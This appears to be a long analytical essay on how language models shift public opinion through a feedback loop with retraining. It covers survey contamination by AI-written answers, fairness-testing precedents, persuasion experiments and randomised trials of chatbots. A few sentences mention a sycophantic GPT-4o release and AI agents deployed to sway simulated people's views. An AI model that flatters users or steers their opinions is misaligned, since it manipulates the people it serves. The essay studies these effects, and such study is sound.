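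A second problem arises if people used AI to answer the human survey. Suppose 50% of the public hold a view, but a model puts the figure at 70%, an error of 20 points. If a fifth of the survey's answers come from the same model, the survey reports 54%, and the model's error appears to be only 16 points. If two fifths do, which is about the share of suspicious responses that Zhang and colleagues found on MTurk, the error appears to be 12 points. The model seems more accurate because the survey contains more of its answers. If a developer then adjusts synthetic respondents to fit this survey, those respondents will reproduce the contamination too.

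This makes it hard to interpret the most favourable result. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that one synthetic platform came close to the answers of 7,755 British participants from seven online sampling services. Agreement with online respondents is convincing only if the researchers know how many of them answered the questions themselves. The match may still be real, and AI use is probably low on some of these services.

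A face-to-face survey is a better standard for judging models' answers. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared several models' answers with those from 1,482 interviews that Chilean pollsters conducted in people's homes. The models were more than 90% accurate on some questions about trust in institutions, but less reliable on other subjects. Respondents are unlikely to have consulted a chatbot in front of an interviewer, so AI-assisted answers probably didn't distort these figures.

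Even an accurate synthetic sample is a poor way to check whether models have changed society, because it measures the model's answers rather than people's. If people changed their minds after the model's training data ended, the model could easily keep giving the old answer, and researchers would wrongly conclude that opinion had not changed.

### How to tell a real change from a false one

A poll answer reflects a person's opinion if they hold that opinion when they answer, wherever it came from. If someone discussed gun laws with a chatbot last week and answers a poll alone today, a pollster should count the answer, even if the chatbot changed their opinion. Their answer would be misleading if the chatbot wrote it and they didn't agree with it.

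| Method | What it prevents or detects | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke records | pasted answers and most current agents | answers that people retype from another screen | loss of privacy, regular updates |
| Probability panel | large numbers of fake respondents | real members who ask a chatbot | recruitment by post |
| Supervised video call | most help during the interview | hidden help off camera | staff time, loss of privacy |
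| Face-to-face interview | nearly all help during the interview | answers meant to please the interviewer | very high cost per interview |

In a probability panel, pollsters choose people at random instead of letting them sign up. Pew Research Center selects home addresses and invites people by letter, according to its *Q&A* (2026). Members have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month on average and receive about $11 per survey, so cheating with AI would earn someone about $22 a month. By Pew's estimate, a person with five fake accounts on sites with open enrolment could make $30,000. Pew has an interest in defending its own method, but its panel members clearly have less financial incentive to cheat. They could still ask a chatbot for help.

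Face-to-face interviews provide the strongest evidence about held opinion. They have historically achieved the highest response rates, but Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) call the cost per interview prohibitive in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* A pollster could save money by using them only to check a larger online survey. Suppose support for a policy rises from 50% to 56% online, but only from 50% to 52% in face-to-face interviews over the same period. If the two surveys cover similar people and nothing else about the surveys has changed, about two points of the online rise are real and four are measurement error. Finding out whether a language model caused the real part requires a comparison with people who did not have the model.

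The check also has to be large enough to detect a small change. The Chilean survey has a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, so two separate surveys of that size can reliably detect only changes of about four points or more. Detecting a two-point change would take about 6,000 interviews in each survey. Interviewing the same people both times reduces the number needed, because it removes much of the random variation between samples. If people's two answers have a correlation of 0.75, the original 1,482 people are enough to detect a two-point change, provided they all agree to a second interview.

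## How does the loop weaken model traits as leading indicators or upper bounds?

Performative feedback can make forecasts of opinion change unreliable when they are based on model tests alone. Such forecasts would be useful because testing a model costs far less than interviewing 6,000 people face to face. Two equations with invented numbers illustrate the problem.

Suppose that 40% of the public support a proposal and that a model gives the supportive answer 60% of the time. In each round, people use the current model, and its developer trains the next one partly on what people thought at the start of the round:

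next public = public + k × (model − public)

next model = 0.75 × public + 0.25 × model

Here k is the response rate, the fraction of the gap that the public closes in one round. The new model is three quarters current public and one quarter old model.

If k is 0.05, the public moves to 41% in the first round and the new model is at 45%, so the opinion gap falls from 20 points to 4. The gap falls to 0.8 points a round later, and the public eventually settles at 41.25%. If k is 0.25, the public and the new model both reach 45% after one round and stay there. The gap ends at zero in both cases, but the public moves four times as far when k is 0.25.

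### A gap that closes while opinion moves

Each round multiplies the gap by 0.25 − k. Adding up all the public's steps gives

total change = first gap × k / (0.75 + k).

| Response rate k | Gap after one round | Gap after two rounds | Public settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (people move away from the model) | 6 | 1.8 | 38.6% |
| 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.8 | 41.25% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 45% |

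The gap closes in every row, even when people move away from the model, because retraining causes most of the closing. After one round, each of the top three rows differs from the next by only one point, which is less than the margin of error of most surveys.

A tester who knew the developer's recipe could work out k from the gaps. A fall from 20 points to 4 is a factor of 0.2, so k must be 0.25 − 0.2, or 0.05. Hardt proves a similar result for his own equation: two rounds of retraining are enough to identify the feedback strength. But outsiders rarely know the recipe. If the new model were 60% old model and 40% public, and k were 0.4, the gaps would still be 20, 4 and 0.8, but the public would end up at 50%. So the same test results fit a change in public opinion of either 1.25 points or 10. Hardt's method also stops working if the feedback strength or the public's own opinion changes between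 rounds, which seems likely over the years between major models.

A similar problem arises with style. In the example of Ann and Bob, retraining brought the model closer to both authors without restoring the variety between them, so Thejaswi and colleagues measure closeness and variety separately.

### A precedent from fairness testing

Researchers in algorithmic fairness described this kind of failure before ChatGPT existed. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) examines programs that predict an outcome so that somebody can change it. In its example, a lender uses a program to predict which loan applicants will become homeowners. The applicants belong to two groups, and 80% of one and 60% of the other have a high income. A low-income applicant has a 30% chance of becoming a homeowner without the loan and an 81% chance with it. Before adopting the program,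 the lender approves 30% of low-income applicants in each group.

The program predicts that people with a high income will become homeowners and people with a low income will not. The prediction for low-income applicants is right 55% of the time in each group, by a hand calculation from the paper's figures. The program is therefore fair by a standard called equality of predictive values, which requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group.

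Suppose lenders use the program to find people in the poorer group who need help, and approve 90% of that group's low-income applicants instead of 30%. About 76% of them become homeowners. The negative prediction is then right for only 24% of low-income applicants in the poorer group, but still right for 55% in the other group. The program no longer meets the fairness standard it met in training, even though neither the program nor the mix of applicants has changed. The difference grows as the program affects lenders' decisions more. It appeared when more people in the poorer group got homes, so it should not be read as harm.

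Some measures stay the same after deployment. The share of positive predictions in each group doesn't change unless the applicants do, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measures based on what would happen without the loan. For example, 70% of low-income applicants in either group would not become homeowners without a loan, and lenders' later decisions don't change that figure.

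The opinion gap resembles the measure that fails, because the model can change half of the answers used to calculate it. The model's own figure of 60% resembles the share of positive predictions. It still describes the model correctly but does not measure the public. The definition of a societal effect resembles the measure that Mishler and Dalmasso recommend, because it compares the public with what it would have been without the model.

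That comparison is harder to make for a chatbot than for a loan. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that one applicant's outcome does not depend on the decisions about other applicants. People who talk to a chatbot also talk to each other, so it may change the opinions of people who have never used it. Their results also come from theory and simulated data, so they show that a measure can fail in this way but not how often it does in practice.

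### The response that no model test measures

Like stubbornness in the network model, the response rate is a property of the public, and it can vary with the subject. In a simulation from *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), 80 AI agents spent 50 rounds arguing against the majority view among 200 simulated people. The agents reversed a weak majority on capitalism and partly shifted opinion on abortion. On feminism, where the majority was strong, they moved people towards neutrality but did not convert them. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but nobody could have predicted these three results by testing the AI agents alone.

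What people publish may also change faster than what they believe. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that writers made few edits to AI-written paragraphs, most of them minor, so most of the AI's slant would reach readers and training data. The two equations represent the public with a single number, but developers train on what people write, while a societal effect on opinion is a change in what people think. If text changes faster than opinion, the gap between the model and recent text will be smaller than the gap between the model and a good survey.

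### When the effect exceeds the bound

As long as k is between 0 and 1, the public in the two equations never moves more than 20 points, the size of the first gap. The first gap is therefore a valid upper bound in this case, but small changes to the example make it invalid.

The loop can amplify a model's bias, so the bias in a single edit is not an upper bound on the shift in average opinion. In the example for the network model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the single-edit bias was 0.03, but average opinion rose by 0.086. In the simple version of that model, the distance from the average opinion to the AI's neutral point is an upper bound, and it was 0.3 in the example. The average cannot pass the neutral point because people only average what they read with what they originally believed.

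When groups respond differently to the model, the public average can also move further than the gap between that average and the model. Suppose half of the public is at 20% support, the other half is at 60%, and the model is at 40%. The gap, which is the supposed upper bound, is then zero. If only the first half uses the model, and it moves a quarter of the way towards the model, its support rises to 25% and the public average rises from 40% to 42.5%.

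People may also never see the model's probabilities. If a chatbot always gives its most probable answer, a 60% chance of support means that every user reads the supportive answer. With k at 0.05, public support then moves towards 100% and rises three points in the first round instead of one. The next model is at 45%, so every user now reads the opposing answer. Support falls to 40.9% in the second round and 38.8% in the third, and keeps falling. Real people with settled opinions would presumably stop the slide, but a tester who relied on the first model's 60% would still have underestimated the initial rise and failed to predict the fall that followed.

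### Effects in the opposite direction

The direction can also be wrong from the start if the test measures a different behaviour from the one that affects people. Stated opinions and editing bias have a correlation of only 0.41, and on atheism they point in opposite directions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) examines a similar problem in tests of social bias, and separates three questions that one bias score can blur:

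- Can the model express a social stereotype when a test asks for it?
- Does it use the stereotype when it is free to abstain?
- Does the stereotype change a decision when the legitimate evidence stays the same?

As the title says, a positive answer to the first question does not reliably predict a positive answer to the last.

Even a correctly measured bias can push people in different directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of their model, the direction in which the AI pushes each person depends on whether the people who influence them are below or above the AI's neutral point. If that point is 0.8, somebody whose friends average 0.5 becomes more favourable because of the AI, and somebody whose friends average 0.9 becomes less favourable. A report that the AI is "biased in favour" then gives the wrong direction for the second person.

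Some people also resist a chatbot's influence. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political position. Participants with moderate views seemed the easiest to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers based the second observation on reading the conversations and call it exploratory. If it is right, the same chatbot could move average opinion towards its own position while driving its strongest opponents further away.

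In Hardt's equation, uneven feedback can give the stable prediction for some items the opposite sign from the signal. But this requires a feedback strength above 1 for those items, and ordinary retraining then moves away from the stable prediction. This case seems unlikely to explain anything about a deployed language model.

### One score for different models

Models that argue for the same position can differ in influence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In one, four models argued for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants or against a federal minimum wage of $15. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who agreed with the model's side immediately afterwards.

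| Source | Tuition | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 19 | 13 |
| Campaign video | 14 | 6 (estimated from an earlier study) |

Every model had the same assigned position, so any slant score based on that position would be identical for all of them. Yet on the minimum wage, Claude's effect was about a third larger than GPT-4.1's. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information cut its average effect from 17 points to 13, while the same instruction slightly increased the effect of the other three models.

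Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had scored only two points apart on Anthropic's even-handedness test. Even-handedness and persuasiveness are different traits, so two models with almost the same even-handedness score could have different effects if somebody used them to campaign. The models all date from 2025, and the researchers told them to persuade, so the ranking may not apply to current models or ordinary conversations.

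A single model can also learn to answer different groups differently. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on feedback that stated each user's party, and the model then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions. An average of the two sets of answers could look neutral even though neither group received neutral answers. An average across separate models that learn from separate audiences could also hide drift if one model moved left and the other right.

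The other parts of a product can also change a model's effect. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental health chatbot for a company's employees. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines, another company's program classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about ordinary stress. A test of the language model alone would find nothing wrong, just as a test of Grok alone would have missed the effect of X's instructions.

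A forecast could also get the average change in opinion right and still miss an important effect, such as whether political parties moved closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with language models to deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss political questions with each other. The two changed people's views in correlated ways. But the deliberative polls brought the parties closer together, and there was no evidence that the conversations did.

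### The case for relying on model traits

A defender of model tests can reasonably reply that most of these failures don't matter if people hardly respond. With k at 0.01, the public in the two equations moves by about a quarter of a point. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning. It concluded that chatbots were probably not a substantial threat to democracy at the time, mainly because it is hard to get many voters to talk to one. The estimate may already be out of date, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested later were more persuasive than campaign videos. It also covers campaigns that have to find an audience, whereas people who use an assistant for their own purposes are already exposed to its default slant without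 anyone paying to reach them.

The loop may also correct itself. The two equations ignore any pull back towards people's original opinions. Suppose that in each round people also recover a tenth of the distance back to 40%. With k at 0.05, support peaks at about 41.1% in the second round and then drifts back towards 40%, because the model now follows the public and nothing keeps it at 60%. If the developer deliberately holds the model at 60%, support settles at 46.7%, leaving a lasting gap of 13.3 points that any competent test can find. In this version, the effect lasts only as long as the gap does, which is a serious argument for continuing to measure gaps. The argument is weaker for people who had no opinion before they used a model, since they have nothing to return to.

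Gaps can rank issues correctly by effect even when they don't predict the size of each effect. If every issue has the same response rate and the same retraining, the total change is the same fraction of the first gap, one sixteenth when k is 0.05, so ranking issues by their gaps also ranks them by their effects. Hardt's stable signals keep their order for a related reason. But unequal responses can reverse the ranking, as in the network model. An issue with a gap of 20 points and a k of 0.05 moves by 1.25 points, while one with a gap of 10 points and a k of 0.25 moves by 2.5.

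The forecast of direction is more robust. For any k between 0 and 1, the public ends up closer to the model's first position than it began. In the experiments with autocomplete, search summaries and historical accounts, average opinion moved towards the slant of the text. Performative feedback can even make such a forecast more reliable, because the model helps to bring about the predicted change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a medical example in which a program predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The forecast was correct, though it may have caused the death. Similarly, a slant can be a good predictor of where opinion will go, whether or not anyone wants that change.

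Developers can also retest every release. This works well against a sudden change, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, if the tests cover it, but less well against a slow one. Suppose a company accepts any model within 5 points of current public opinion, each release is 4 points above that opinion, and the public moves a quarter of the way toward each release before the next one. Every release passes, and after ten of them the public has moved by 10 points. If the company instead compared each release with the original public figure of 40%, the third would fail, at 46%. An old survey is useful for detecting drift, although the company would still have to find out how much of the drift had other causes.

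Fairness researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reports a central finding of earlier work that enforcing fairness in each round may not ensure it over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. The problem may have a remedy, since Kehrenberg and colleagues cite an algorithm that other researchers designed to preserve fairness across deployments.

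People may also turn against a model they think is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. These people also wrote more and argued more. ChatGPT was significantly more persuasive after a statement that it had biases in no particular direction than after the partisan warning. This may help explain why the general warnings in the autocomplete experiments failed.

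A reduction of 28% would lower k from 0.05 to 0.036, and the total change in the two equations from 1.25 points to about 0.9. So suspicion weakens the effect without reversing it. It also makes the effect harder to forecast, because a politician's speech can change a model's reputation in a day without changing any of its test results. And the people who resisted ChatGPT in this experiment were mostly resisting a view that most economists hold, so resistance does not always correct an error.

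### When a trait is a leading indicator

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) would judge a model only by its effects compared with what an organisation did before. They write about government services. In one example, the designers of a program to reduce the number of people in jail before trial compared it with the courts' existing rule for setting priorities. They reject a comparison with a world without any model because nobody can observe that world after deployment. Their standard is sound for a model already in use. But a developer has to decide whether to release a model before it has had any effects, so an imperfect early sign of those effects is still useful.

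What the sign has to satisfy depends on the forecast:

| Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Direction of the change | The test matches what people use the product for, and people on balance move towards the output. |
| Which of two issues will move more | The conditions for direction hold, and differences in response rates are too small to outweigh the difference in gaps. |
| Size of the change | The forecaster also knows the response rate, how many people use the product, how they influence each other and how the developer retrains the model. |

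The experiments on slanted text give some support to forecasts of direction. There is much less evidence for forecasts of the order of issues, because few studies have measured how the response to the same model varies from issue to issue. Nobody can yet meet the conditions for forecasting size.

Timing matters for all three. In the two equations, the gap is informative before the public has used the model and almost useless two rounds later. A tester therefore has to record the gap before release and keep that record instead of replacing it with the latest version's gap. Testers can no longer fully do this for new chatbots, because the public has been using their predecessors since 2022. A new model may have a small gap partly because older models have already moved people towards the same position.

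The relation also has to hold after the score is published. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital programs that predict which patients will have to return soon after discharge. A high score leads the hospital to offer follow-up care, the patient stays well, and the forecast turns out to be wrong. A bias score that leads a company to correct its model fails as a forecast in the same way. This doesn't make the test a bad warning, but an analyst who later compared old scores with changes in opinion would find that the indicator had predicted nothing.

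Economists trust building permits as a leading indicator because they have long records of permits and of the construction that followed. No comparable record yet links the traits of language models to later changes in opinion. Until one exists, a model trait can support a forecast of which way opinion will move under the conditions that the experiments covered, but forecasts beyond those conditions are mostly guesses.

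### When a trait is an upper bound

An upper bound has to hold in the worst case, so its conditions are stricter:

- The trait and the effect have to use the same scale. A rise of 0.03 in a classifier's score for a post does not mean that another 3% of people support the proposal.
- The bound has to cover the most extreme output that people receive, from any version or competing model they use. An average over neutral test questions is not enough.
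- Nobody may move past the output or away from it. Conversations between people may average their opinions but not push them to extremes.
- The tester has to calculate the gap for each group separately and then add up the possible changes.

In the example where half the public is at 20% and the other half at 60%, the last condition replaces the false bound of zero with a bound of 10 points in either direction. The average would rise by 10 points if only the first half moved all the way to the model's level, and fall by 10 points if only the second half did.

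The condition that nobody moves away from the model's output is the hardest to defend. A public at 40% that moved away from a model at 60% could in principle fall to zero, a shift of 40 points when the gap was only 20. The evidence so far suggests that only some people react this way, but an upper bound has to allow for such reactions unless somebody can rule them out.

A bound that meets every condition may be too loose to inform a decision. In the original example, the bound is 20 points if people read supportive answers 60% of the time, and 60 points if the chatbot always gives its most probable answer. The actual change in that example, with k at 0.05, was 1.25 points.

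## What measurements would make the forecasts more reliable?

To estimate the public's response rate, researchers have to change what people receive from a model and then measure what those people think, write or do.

### Taking a chatbot away or handing one out

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants during that time. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), whose members also met more people in person.

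A test of ChatGPT's answers would probably not have predicted this. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. But without it, some asked friends, relatives and colleagues instead. A randomised trial can therefore find a societal effect that has no obvious model-level indicator.

The trial estimates what happens when existing users stop, which may differ from what would have happened if they had never started. Opinions that a chatbot has already changed may well persist through a two-week break, so a similar trial could miss them. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depend on it at work probably declined.

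Researchers can also give people access to a model instead of taking it away. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor. The chatbot attached warnings to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. In line with this advice, among patients with access, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

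Only 17% of the patients who had access used the chatbot. Dividing the 4.6-point effect by 0.17 gives an effect of 27 points on those who did. The 4.6-point figure is the better forecast for a hospital that plans to offer the same chatbot, while the 27-point figure describes patients who choose to use it and may not hold for the other 83%. Prescriptions fell mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

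### When people without access meet people with it

A randomised trial can miss an effect completely if the effect spreads from one group to the other. In the earlier example from the network model of edited posts, everyone starts at 0.5 and s is 0.2. If a random half of the users get the AI and everyone reads the same mixture of edited and unedited posts, both halves settle at 0.55. Researchers who compared them would find no difference, although the AI had moved everyone by 0.05.

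Chen and colleagues also randomised the doctors, to check whether they changed their habits after meeting chatbot users. One group of doctors saw no patients with access to the chatbot, while half of the other group's patients had access. If the doctors had changed their habits, patients without access would have received different treatment from the two groups. The researchers found no such difference. But only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, or about one in twelve of the second group's patients, and doctors might adapt if most of their patients used it.

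Researchers can include indirect effects by randomising whole towns or schools, though this makes the estimate less precise. If answers from people in the same town have a correlation of 0.01, then by the standard formula 1,000 interviews in one town give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. A trial therefore needs many towns, because interviewing more people in each one soon adds little.

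A company could do something similar by releasing a new version to randomly chosen regions first and using the regions still waiting as the comparison. This would estimate the effect on a whole community, including people who never use the product. The comparison ends when the last region gets the new version, so it would miss effects that take years. Posts also cross regional borders, so the new version could affect the waiting regions too. And since most regions already have chatbots, a company can now stagger only new versions or features, so it can't measure the effect of the first chatbots this way.

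### Experiments inside a chatbot

Qiu and colleagues propose that AI companies run randomised experiments in their own chatbots, because the companies have many users and can follow them for a long time. Companies already try new versions on small groups, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update, but that trial measured whether users liked the new version. To measure a societal effect, a company would also have to ask users of both the old and new versions for their opinions, in surveys answered without AI help.

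Such an experiment could also test the complete loop. The company would train one successor on the first group's feedback and another on the second group's. If the original versions differed in slant and their users' opinions then moved apart, the company could check whether the successors differed too. To separate the effect of changed opinions from that of the versions' different answers, it would need both groups to rate the same set of answers.

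The result would describe only the difference between two versions. If both had the same slant on abortion, both groups' views might shift equally, and the comparison would not detect the shift. Giving a million people a deliberately slanted version would also be hard to justify, though a company can reasonably randomise between two versions it would be willing to release anyway.

Outsiders can run smaller experiments without a company's permission. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. In early 2026 Agarwal and Sen used a similar method to study Google's AI-written search summaries. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to see either ordinary search pages or pages from which an extension had removed the summaries. They report in ProMarket that a summary reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and increased searches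 without any click by 34.5%. People who saw the summaries did not rate their searches as better.

The 2026 paper *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* compares searches as they happened, without randomising. It reports that people clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The rate was 47% lower with a summary, but Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway, so the researchers make no causal claim. Randomising whether a summary appears would rule out that explanation. The two studies cover different people and dates, so the gap between 47% and 39.8% doesn't exactly measure the error from not randomising.

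An experiment with 1,000 people also barely changes publishers' income, so the extension can't measure how publishers would respond if summaries reduced visits for everyone. They may produce less, which would leave later models with less new text to learn from.

### How far can a company move its users?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for a company's influence on the people who use its product. For each change the company could make, take the distance between what a user does now and what that user would do after the change, and average it over all users. Performative power is the largest such average:

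performative power = largest value, over possible changes, of the average distance.

Distances are never negative, so opposite movements don't cancel out. If a change moved half of a chatbot's users 10 points to the left and the other half 10 points to the right, the average opinion would stay the same, but performative power would be at least 10 points. But an experiment can't observe the same user both with and without the change, so researchers would notice the two movements only if they knew which groups to compare.

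The definition covers every change the company could make, but an experiment tests only a few, so researchers usually obtain a lower bound. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) obtained one for online search in *An engine not a camera*. Their browser extension randomly rearranged search results for 85 volunteers over five months and recorded 56,971 clicks. It delayed each page by about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice.

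| Change to the page | Effect on clicks on Google's top result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | fell from 43% to 24% of clicks |
| Moved down two places | fell by 27 percentage points |
| Moved down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes added | fell by 66% |

The last row compares pages with and without the adverts and boxes. It covers only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

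In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks. A search engine that learned only from clicks would therefore tend to confirm whichever of these rankings it already used. But the result Google originally ranked first received more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed there, which suggests that relevance still provides a stable signal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to get from clicks to a company's influence on a market. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two places. With an average effect of 0.8 × 66%, Google can influence

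0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 = 30%

of the site's traffic. This step from individual searches to the whole population assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's. That is reasonable for searches over a short period, but much less so for opinions, which people discuss.

A similar experiment with a chatbot could estimate the response rate directly. Suppose one group uses a version that gives the supportive answer 60% of the time, and the other uses a version that gives it 40%. If support is then one percentage point higher in the first group, the response rate is 1/20, or 0.05. By the calculation that gave 6,000 interviews for a two-point change, detecting a one-point difference takes about 24,000 people in each group. A large company could recruit that many, but a university team with a browser extension probably could not. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues needed only 85 people because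 each contributed hundreds of clicks and the effect was large. They had also recruited people they trusted, who may not search like everyone else.

Researchers also can't test too large a change. An experiment on Bing that was part of the European Commission's case against Google ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

Performative power also describes one company at a time. Hardt and colleagues find that, in a simple theoretical market, two companies with interchangeable services can each have no performative power, because users can switch to the other. Chatbots from different companies share many slants, so together the companies could have a large effect on the public even if each had little power of its own.

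### Three models in a row

Measuring successive models is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Suppose the same test gives 60 for the first model, 50 for the second and 46 for the third. The first change is −10 and the second is −4. If each model is a fixed number plus b times the previous one, then

b = −4 / −10 = 0.4.

The fixed number is 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 26, so the series approaches 26/(1 − 0.4), or about 43.3. Hardt proves that this method works even if the models are still far from settling. With several issues, one can estimate b by multiplying the two changes for each issue, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared first changes. This reduces random error if b is the same for every issue.

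Anyone who can test three versions can do this calculation. The table shows how wrong the result can be if something else changes between the rounds. The first two models still score 60 and 50.

| What changes before the third model | Third score | Estimated b | Estimated end point | Actual end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 0.4 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| News lowers the fixed number from 26 to 20 | 40 | 1 | none | 33.3 |
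| People respond more strongly, and b rises to 0.5 | 51 | −0.1 | 50.9 | 52 |

In the second row, the forecaster would expect the score to fall without limit. In the third, people have become more responsive to the model, yet the estimate suggests they react against it. The forecast of the end point is still close, but only by luck.

Small errors in the test scores can also change the forecast substantially. If the true scores are 60, 50 and 46 but the test gives 60, 51 and 45, the estimated b rises to 0.67 and the forecast falls from 43.3 to 33.

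The estimated ratio of 0.4 also reflects the developer's choices, not just the public's response. If the developer uses regularisation with a penalty of 0.5, a ratio of 0.4 means that b is 0.6. The forecast of 43.3 still holds as long as the developer keeps the same penalty.

Hardt also proves that two series with different starting models approach each other at a rate that doesn't depend on outside events, as long as the events affect both equally. A laboratory could use this to measure b by giving two models to random halves of its users and training a separate successor for each half. Suppose the models start at 60 and 40, b is 0.4, and news has lowered the fixed number to 20. The successors score 44 and 36. The difference has fallen from 20 to 8, and dividing 8 by 20 gives the correct b of 0.4 despite the news. This method requires that the two halves have little influence on each other,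 and the laboratory would have to pay for twice as many models.

### Reference points from before 2022

Surveys and web archives from before ChatGPT's release record what people thought and wrote when chatbots had hardly influenced them. Anyone with access to these records can measure how much a new model differs from them, and later models can't change the result. This is why, in the earlier example, the slow drift showed up in comparisons with the original survey but not in comparisons with current opinion.

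The rest of the measurement has to stay fixed too. A company that grades every release with its newest model may not know whether a change in the score comes from the release or the grader. It can avoid this by keeping the old grader and prompts, and by occasionally retesting an old model.

A survey taken before chatbots were widely used can't show what the public would think today without them. Suppose support for a proposal was 40% in 2021 and is 46% in 2026. Those figures are consistent with several different effects. If support would have stayed at 40% without chatbots, they raised it by six points. If it would have risen by one point a year, to 45%, they raised it by one. If it would have reached 48%, they lowered it by two.

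More old surveys would make the earlier trend clearer, but they couldn't show whether it would have continued. Looking for sudden changes when a new version appears, as Qiu and colleagues did with WildChat, partly avoids this problem, but it can't detect a slow change in opinion with no clear starting date.

Old surveys also don't cover new issues or new adults. Somebody who is 20 in 2026 was 15 in 2021, too young for most opinion polls, so researchers have no earlier answers from people who formed their first opinions with a chatbot's help. For this group, a randomised comparison is probably the only good option.

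### Learning from people while changing them

Rodemann and colleagues use German employment records from 1975 to 2017 to illustrate their trade-off between changing people and learning about them. In their example, a job centre predicts who will be unemployed for a long time and sends those people to training. If the training works, many of them find jobs, and the new records no longer show what would have happened without the training. A model trained on those records may then be wrong about job seekers elsewhere.

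The researchers calculate an upper limit on the error for the wider population. This limit rises as the job centre sends more people to training. The actual error may stay small, since the limit covers the worst case, and retraining on the changed records can sometimes lower the limit. But a developer with a lot of influence can't rely on the size of its dataset alone to guarantee a small error.

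One remedy is to leave a randomly chosen group untreated. For the job centre, this means withholding training from people who might benefit. For a chatbot company, it could mean keeping some users on an older version, which withholds less from them, but the older version would still influence them.

Learning how people respond requires multiple releases as well as data. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of releases their method needs grows with the number of parameters, and they prove that this number is close to the minimum when the developer wants high accuracy and assumes nothing about how people respond. Hardt's calculation needs only three models because it assumes a simple, constant response. A company must either make such assumptions or release more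 models to test them.

A company could vary a model's slant on ten issues and measure the public's response to each change, without needing to learn how the public responds to billions of parameters. This would provide the response rates that forecasts of opinion currently lack, though it would not guarantee a stable model.

### Who measures these effects today?

Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers and outside researchers gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the papers were selected, because the outside papers had to be peer-reviewed studies of these subjects, while a developer's report received a zero for anything it left out. The scores measure the amount of detail, not the quality of the tests.

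Developers' reporting on bias has also declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study, which covers reports up to 2025. One developer told the researchers that bias was not a priority and that companies played it down because of the political climate.

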